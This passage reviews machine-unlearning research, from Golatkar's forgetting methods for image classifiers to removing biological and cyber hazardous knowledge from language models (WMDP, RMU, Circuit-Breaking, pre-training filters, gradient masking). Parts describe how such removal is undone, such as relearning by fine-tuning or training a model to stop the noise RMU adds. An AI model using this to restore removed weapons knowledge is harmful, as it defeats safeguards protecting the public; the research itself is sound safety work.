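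Forgetting doesn't require resemblance to a retrained model either. Goel and colleagues point out that a network with random initial weights contains no information about the forget set, yet it resembles no trained network and would fail any test that checks for similar outputs. Golatkar's definition can cover this case because it allows any reference process that never used the forget set, including one that sets the weights at random. But this makes it hard to prove that a network hasn't forgotten, since a mismatch with one retrained model might only mean that the tester chose the wrong reference, and nobody can try every possible one.

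Another objection is that different training data can lead to the same weights, as Anvith Thudi and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). Suppose a model learns the average of some numbers. A batch containing 1 and 3 changes the model in exactly the same way as a batch containing 2 and 2. An owner who trained on the first batch could produce a training log listing the second, and the weights would be consistent with it. If unlearning were judged by the weights alone, the owner could claim to have unlearned the 1 and the 3 without changing the model.

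Strictly speaking, this objection does not apply to Golatkar's definition, which concerns the distribution of weights that a procedure produces rather than a single set of weights. But an auditor usually has only one network to examine. Thudi and colleagues concluded that the only claim an owner can have audited is that they ran a particular algorithm.

### Slightly altered images

An attacker can also try measurements that the developers of a method never thought of. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made 100 copies of each deleted image with slight random noise in the pixels, and counted how many copies the unlearned and the retrained model classified correctly. They call the ratio residual knowledge:

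r = (share of copies the unlearned model recognizes) / (share the retrained model recognizes).

A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some trace of the image. Hsu and colleagues tested Golatkar's first two methods on a set of 200 images in each of five CIFAR-10 classes, deleting half of one class. The standard readouts, averaged over three runs, were:

| | Error on forget set | Error on retain set | Test error | Deleted images that the attack identified as training data | Average gap from retraining |
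|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 95.3% | 7.82 points |
| Retrained model | 8.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 73.0% | 0 |
| NTK forgetting | 7.0% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 84.0% | 3.23 points |
| Fisher forgetting | 12.7% | 7.3% | 11.2% | 52.7% | 9.49 points |

By this measure, Fisher forgetting left the network further from the retrained model than doing nothing would have. NTK forgetting did well except on the membership attack. The paper's main table reports how often the attack failed, so NTK forgetting's score of 16.00, the lowest of the four methods listed for this data set, means that the attack worked best against it. This agrees with the paper's text, which gives NTK forgetting the highest attack accuracy. The attack also raises many false alarms. On the full CIFAR-10, it identified 77.5% of the deleted images as training data for a retrained model that was trained without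 them.

The noisy copies revealed more. After NTK forgetting, 11% of the deleted images had a ratio above 1 with noise of 0.013 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is too faint to see. With noise of 0.031, 48% did. The ratio also stayed above 1 when Hsu and colleagues replaced the random noise with projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for an effective alteration. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which ignores the network's curvature.

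Fisher forgetting failed in a different way. At the highest noise level, the scrubbed network misclassified more than 40% of the copies, compared with 31% for the retrained one. The scrubbed and retrained networks disagreed on 22% of the copies, while the original and retrained networks disagreed on only 18%. The scrubbing noise had apparently made the network fragile, and unusual fragility around certain images can also reveal a deletion.

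The NTK result is less conclusive than it looks, because retrained models differ from one another. In the noise tests, the retrained model misclassified 13 of the 100 deleted images even before Hsu and colleagues added noise. The mean and standard deviation reported for the three retrained models imply that the other two misclassified only six each. The model produced by NTK forgetting misclassified seven. Compared with the retrained model that made 13 errors, it seems to retain information about the deleted images, but compared with either of the others, it would seem to have forgotten slightly too much. The paper doesn't calculate the ratio for one retrained model against another, which would be the obvious control.

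The retrained model had probably also seen the deleted images, because Hsu and colleagues first trained every network for the small data set on all of CIFAR-10, from which the small set comes. A model that had never seen the images would probably recognize fewer of their copies, so this flaw likely makes the reported ratios too low. The two flaws may bias the results in opposite directions, and the 48% figure is better treated as evidence of a difference than as a measure of how many images the network remembers.

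Hsu and colleagues also argue that such disagreements are inevitable. Their proof uses the fact that on a sphere in many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half the surface. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. On a sphere of radius 1 in that many dimensions, at least 84% of the points lie within 0.03 of such a region. So if two models disagree on half of all possible inputs, a small change to almost any image will produce a disagreement. But Hsu and colleagues assume this level of disagreement, which is most of what they need to prove. They also treat an upper limit on how often the two models differ greatly as the actual frequency. The case for residual knowledge therefore depends on the experiments.

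Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the network to keep its accuracy on the retain set while making errors on noisy copies of the forget set. It reduced the average gap to 2.60 points. Since the owner has no retrained model to match, RURK can only lower the ratio, and it can lower it too far. On the full CIFAR-10 with the strongest noise, the network misclassified more than 60% of the copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above 1, but under Golatkar's definition it is also a failure, because of the Streisand effect.

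### Relearning and internal features

The new results make relearn time harder to interpret, although it looks like a more direct test. Hsu and colleagues counted the epochs of fine-tuning needed to bring the loss on the forget set within 5% of the original model's. After they deleted half a class from the small data set, the retrained model took 3.3 epochs and the Fisher-scrubbed model took 3.0. These times are close, even though Fisher scrubbing had the largest gap in the table above.

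After a whole class was deleted, the retrained model relearned it in one epoch, the model treated with Fisher forgetting in 3.3, and the one treated with NTK forgetting in 9.7. NTK forgetting had ruined the network, which classified only 25% of the retained images correctly, no better than always naming the same one of the four remaining classes, so its longer relearning time is not evidence of better forgetting. (Earlier benchmarks found the opposite problem, a network that still worked well but also recognized most of the deleted class.) The retrained model's single epoch is suspicious too, because relearning a class took 12.7 epochs on the full CIFAR-10, where retraining started from random weights. The small network had probably learned the deleted class during its earlier training on all ten classes, although it was supposed never to have seen it.

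Goel and colleagues add that relearn times from different training procedures are not comparable, because they depend on the learning rate and the loss threshold. Their interclass confusion test avoids this problem, but the tester has to plant wrong labels before training. The test can therefore expose a weak method, but it cannot show whether a network already in use has forgotten a particular person's photographs.

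Hsu and colleagues describe a similar 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who trained networks on some poisoned (maliciously altered) images and then used unlearning methods to remove their influence. The networks still showed the harmful behaviour the images had taught them, but networks retrained on clean data did not.

Other researchers examine the network's internal features. Yongwoo Kim, Sungmin Cha and Donghyun Kim reported in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) that some leading methods mostly change the final layer and leave these features close to the original model's, while others badly damage them. Similar features don't prove that information remains, because a network can learn to detect fur and ears from cats alone. A model retrained without dogs may therefore have many of the same features as one that saw them, so this test also needs a retrained model for comparison.

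### Comparing many networks

If forgetting is a property of distributions, the natural test is to compare many unlearned networks with many retrained ones. The organizers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, did this by running each submitted method hundreds of times and comparing the resulting networks with hundreds of retrained ones. For each deleted example, they reduced each network's output to a single number based on its confidence and looked for a rule that would separate the two groups.

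The score is based on differential privacy. Two kinds of model are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely for one kind as for the other, apart from a small allowance δ. Suppose a confidence above some threshold occurs in 50% of the unlearned networks but only 10% of the retrained ones. That outcome is five times as likely after unlearning, so ε must be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, if we ignore δ. If no rule can separate the two groups, the estimate is close to zero. The organizers combined the estimates for all the deleted examples and lowered the scores of methods that reduced accuracy.

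This procedure matches Golatkar's definition much better than a comparison with one retrained model, and it accounts for variation between retrained models. It still gives only a lower limit on ε, because an attacker who combines several outputs or inspects the weights might distinguish between networks that the organizers' rules could not. It also requires hundreds of retrainings, which researchers may accept for a single evaluation. A company handling a deletion request would have to trust that the method works as well on its own network and data as it did in the evaluation.

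## From deleting data to removing hazardous knowledge from language models

Unlike someone who sends a deletion request, a developer who wants a language model to be useless to anyone building a biological weapon cannot identify the data to remove. The model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in hundreds of billions of tokens of text, and much of what it learns about viruses comes from textbooks, journals and news reports that have nothing to do with weapons.

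Golatkar's definition of forgetting does not fit this aim, because it lets a model keep whatever it can learn from the remaining data. A language model retrained without 100 virology papers would probably still answer most questions about their contents. This is complete forgetting for an author who withdrew the papers, but it does not help a developer who needs capability removal. Capability removal means making the model unable to do a kind of task, whichever training examples taught it.

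Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, rank unlearning tasks by difficulty. Removing the effect of known training examples is the easiest. Removing knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and removing abilities that arise when a model combines several skills is the hardest, because nobody can trace these abilities to particular documents. For example, a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. No forget set is complete in such a case, because every document that contributes to the ability may be harmless and useful for something else. Barez and colleagues consider privacy requests the most viable use of unlearning.

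Stephen Casper's 2023 post *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* argues for models that can do only what their application requires. One commenter pointed out that if hazardous knowledge came from particular documents, a developer could leave them out of the training data. Another replied that removing the worst documents would still help if it forced the model to work out the rest in written steps, which people can monitor.

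### Golatkar's methods without a forget set

Fisher forgetting would at least be practical, since the Fisher values for a model with seven billion weights take up only 28 gigabytes at four bytes each. But the method calculates its noise from the retain set alone. Leaving a few thousand virology papers out of hundreds of billions of tokens hardly changes the Fisher values, so the noise for deleting virology would be almost the same as for deleting chess. That may be acceptable for deleting a handful of photographs, which a network could memorize in weights that matter little for anything else. But virology probably shares its weights with the rest of biology, and the method protects those weights by adding little noise to them.

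NTK forgetting would need far too much memory. It also relies on the original model and the one trained without the removed data starting from the same pre-trained weights. A model that had never seen any virology would have to start from random weights, and nothing would keep it close to the original throughout pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text.

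Mixed-linear forgetting fails for a simpler reason: it never changes the core weights. In a language model, those weights would come from pre-training, which is also the source of the hazardous knowledge. Setting the user weights to zero would restore the core model with all of that knowledge intact. The method could still suit a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on its own confidential protocols and later wants to remove them.

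### Misdirection instead of scrubbing

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a multiple-choice test to define the knowledge to be removed. (This Li is not the author of MUBox.) Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to the truly dangerous kind but stop short of it, so publishing them gives an attacker little help. They withheld another 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the proxy is reasonable.

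The same paper introduced the method that later researchers call RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next while processing a text:

1. Make two copies of the trained model and freeze one of them.
2. Run a sample of hazardous text through the other copy, and adjust its weights so that the activations at one chosen layer move towards a fixed random vector.
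3. Run ordinary text through both copies, and keep the activations of the adjustable copy close to those of the frozen one.
4. Repeat, changing only the chosen layer and the two before it.

If h is the adjustable copy's activation, h₀ the frozen copy's and u the random vector, the training minimizes

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²,

where c sets the length of the target and α the weight given to preserving other abilities. One version of the paper calls the method CUT and uses a more specific target. It takes the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that casts it as a novice in a subject and one that casts it as an expert, and shifts the original activations in that direction.

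Scrubbing is meant to estimate what the weights would be if the model had never been trained on the forget set. RMU instead pushes the activations toward a random vector so that the later layers cannot use them. Because the aim is to disrupt a whole subject, a sample of hazardous text is enough, provided that the effect spreads to related text outside the sample.

Li and colleagues compared CUT with three existing methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on all three tests.

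| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

SSD, which chooses weights by their Fisher values, is the nearest thing here to a test of Golatkar's approach on hazardous knowledge. It removed about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing in biology and half on MMLU, so it damaged general knowledge more than its target. CUT removed 89% of the advantage in biology and under 5% on MMLU overall, but accuracy fell sharply on MMLU's questions about virology and computer security, including introductory material that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the harm to general abilities.

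### Relearning as a test of removal

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the exam might miss. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the right answer in the model's activations, but it did little better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers produced only gibberish. They took the probe's failure as a sign that CUT had done more than hide the information.

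Gibberish is also an obvious sign of tampering, since a model that had never been trained on virology would write fluent but uninformed answers. Golatkar would call this the Streisand effect. It matters less here than in a privacy case, because a developer has no reason to hide that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Whether someone can restore that knowledge matters more.

Barez and colleagues cite an analysis by Andy Arditi, which found that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the model adds to its activations when it detects a hazardous subject. If so, the knowledge may remain in the weights, and to recover it an attacker only has to train the model to stop adding the noise. A probe could easily miss knowledge hidden by the noise.

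Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how quickly the knowledge returns. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, applied RMU to remove its knowledge of biology, and then trained it further on a mixture of biology and other articles. It matched the original model's performance on biology after 13 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for a model initially trained without the articles labelled as biology.

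In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on models with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data of some models and applied Circuit-Breaking to others after training. Circuit-Breaking is a relative of RMU that turns the activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as the Circuit-Breaking models could.

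Training on the hazardous subject mixes the recovery of old knowledge with the learning of new facts, and Golatkar's relearn time has the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which teaches almost nothing about biological threats. Circuit-Breaking's protection quickly disappeared, so the knowledge that came back must already have been in the weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

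Even the filtered models can learn the subject eventually. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that an attacker who can train a model briefly can probably train it for longer. They expect the attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, since dangerous material should be harder to collect than the proxy they used.

### Comparison with models that never learned

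Most studies of unlearning in language models have no retrained model to compare with, because pre-training costs too much. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to providing one, and O'Brien and colleagues released them partly for this purpose. Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list and keeps documents with fewer than two of them. The stricter version removes all the others, which made up 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A milder version sends some of these to a trained classifier, which can readmit harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects.

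These models are imperfect stand-ins for Golatkar's retrained model. The filter removes harmless documents and can miss hazardous ones, and the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to make up for what was removed. A handful of models is also too few to measure how much such models vary, which was the problem with Hsu and colleagues' comparisons.

They are still good enough to show a problem with multiple-choice scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left a subset of 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On that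 version, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing and slightly lower than models treated with Circuit-Breaking, but on the multiple-choice subset the Circuit-Breaking models scored lower. A treated model that scores below one that was never trained on the subject has probably lost both knowledge and some of its ability to answer exam questions. CUT's 29.3% on the full set may partly reflect the same damage.

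The usual way of scoring is nevertheless still in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both measure unlearning on WMDP by how accurately Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, answers its questions. *UnlearningSoup* combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one number, their root mean square. If lower always counts as better, a model that gets every question wrong beats one that guesses, although it would need to know the answers to avoid them every time. A commenter on Casper's post had proposed a score that is highest at 25% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing, and falls on either side.

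Filtered models can still use hazardous information they are given, a limit that closed-book tests would not reveal. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit-Breaking blocked this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with such a passage. *Position* (2026), which calls for treating capability control as a separate goal from alignment, recommends combining control of the training data, changes to the model, and safeguards on its inputs, outputs and actions, because each fails in different ways.

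### Keeping removable knowledge in separate weights

A filter also depends on good labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, which means that most of the documents it flags are harmless. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps the flagged text in training but restricts what it can change. It is a variant of gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. For the Wikipedia model it works like this:

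1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology, namely one of the 32 attention heads (units that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, update only the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on everything else, which may include biology that the labels missed.
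5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

The last step resembles the exact deletion of all user data in mixed-linear forgetting, but it does not guarantee exact deletion. Golatkar kept the core weights fixed, whereas this method trains the reserved weights and the other weights together. Even with perfect labels, the reserved weights influence how the other weights change because they are active in step 4.

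The leakage was small in a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the labelled text has trained the reserved weights to predict Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

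On Wikipedia, the masked model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, seven times as many as the RMU model and the same number as a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Part of this resistance may come from the masked model being weaker overall, because in the later stages of relearning it behaved much like a biology-filtered model whose training had stopped early. Shilov and colleagues also expressed the side effects as lost computing. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the masked model performed like an ordinary model trained with 38% less computing, compared with 7% less for the filter that removed only biology and 67% less for the strict one. On general knowledge, the masked model's loss was about 5%.

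In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan report worse results from using gradient masking to confine memorized passages to certain neurons. Their model performed worse than an ordinary one even before they removed those neurons, and removing them did more harm the longer the model had been trained. Shilov and colleagues' step 3 may prevent some of this, because it trains the remaining weights to work alone. But Shilov and colleagues' largest model is tiny by current standards, too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, and Wikipedia's biology articles are only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

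### Fisher information in language models

Fisher values have found a new use in language models, as a guide to which weights to train. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, start from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Starting from a random A and a zero B, the correction learned to forget too slowly. Their method, FILA, computes for each weight the ratio

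(Fisher value on the forget set) / (Fisher value on the retain set)

and uses it to move the part of W that matters most for the forget set into BA before training begins. Training then lowers the probability of each unwanted token and raises that of the likeliest alternative. The loss for each token is 1 + p(unwanted token) − p(likeliest alternative), which always lies between 0 and 2. The common alternative, gradient ascent, raises the ordinary loss, which has no upper limit, so training can go on damaging the model.

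The ratio is closer to the comparison in SSD than to Golatkar's formula. Cha and colleagues deleted particular passages for privacy and copyright reasons, which is closer to Golatkar's task than to Li and colleagues'.

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes VILA, which corrects FILA's estimate of Fisher information. In FILA, Cha and colleagues define Fisher information as the variance of a gradient but estimate it by the average square, which equals the variance only if the average gradient is zero. If two texts give gradients of 3 and 5 for some weight, the average square is 17 but the variance is 1.

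*FIRM* (2026) uses Fisher values to help remove hazardous knowledge, and its tests include WMDP. The method is for federated unlearning, in which several parties train adapters on their own data and a server merges them. Each party estimates its Fisher values from only 20 text sequences of at most 512 tokens, whereas Golatkar's formula uses the full retain set. Barez and colleagues also mention methods that rescale gradients by an approximate inverse of the Fisher matrix, which are closer in form to Golatkar's Newton step.

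### Golatkar's influence on this work

Golatkar's direct influence on this work is slight. Li and colleagues cite him once, in a list of methods for "erasing specific samples or facts", which they contrast with removing whole domains. Cha and colleagues cite him as background on image classification, and credit their way of estimating Fisher information to research on continual learning and model compression. Barez and colleagues do not cite him, and refer to later papers when they discuss relearning time. Casper's post, *Deep Ignorance* and *Beyond Data Filtering* do not cite him either. The later researchers' relearning tests and use of separate weights resemble his, but there is no evidence that they took the ideas from him.

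A more indirect connection is through the people who tested his methods. Five of the six people who wrote *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, including Goel, later co-authored either the WMDP paper or *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Barez and colleagues cite *Towards Adversarial Evaluations* when they call for tests that try to recover what a model has supposedly forgotten.

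Golatkar's own known work on generative models concerns copyright, and he has made no known public statement on removing hazardous capabilities from language models.
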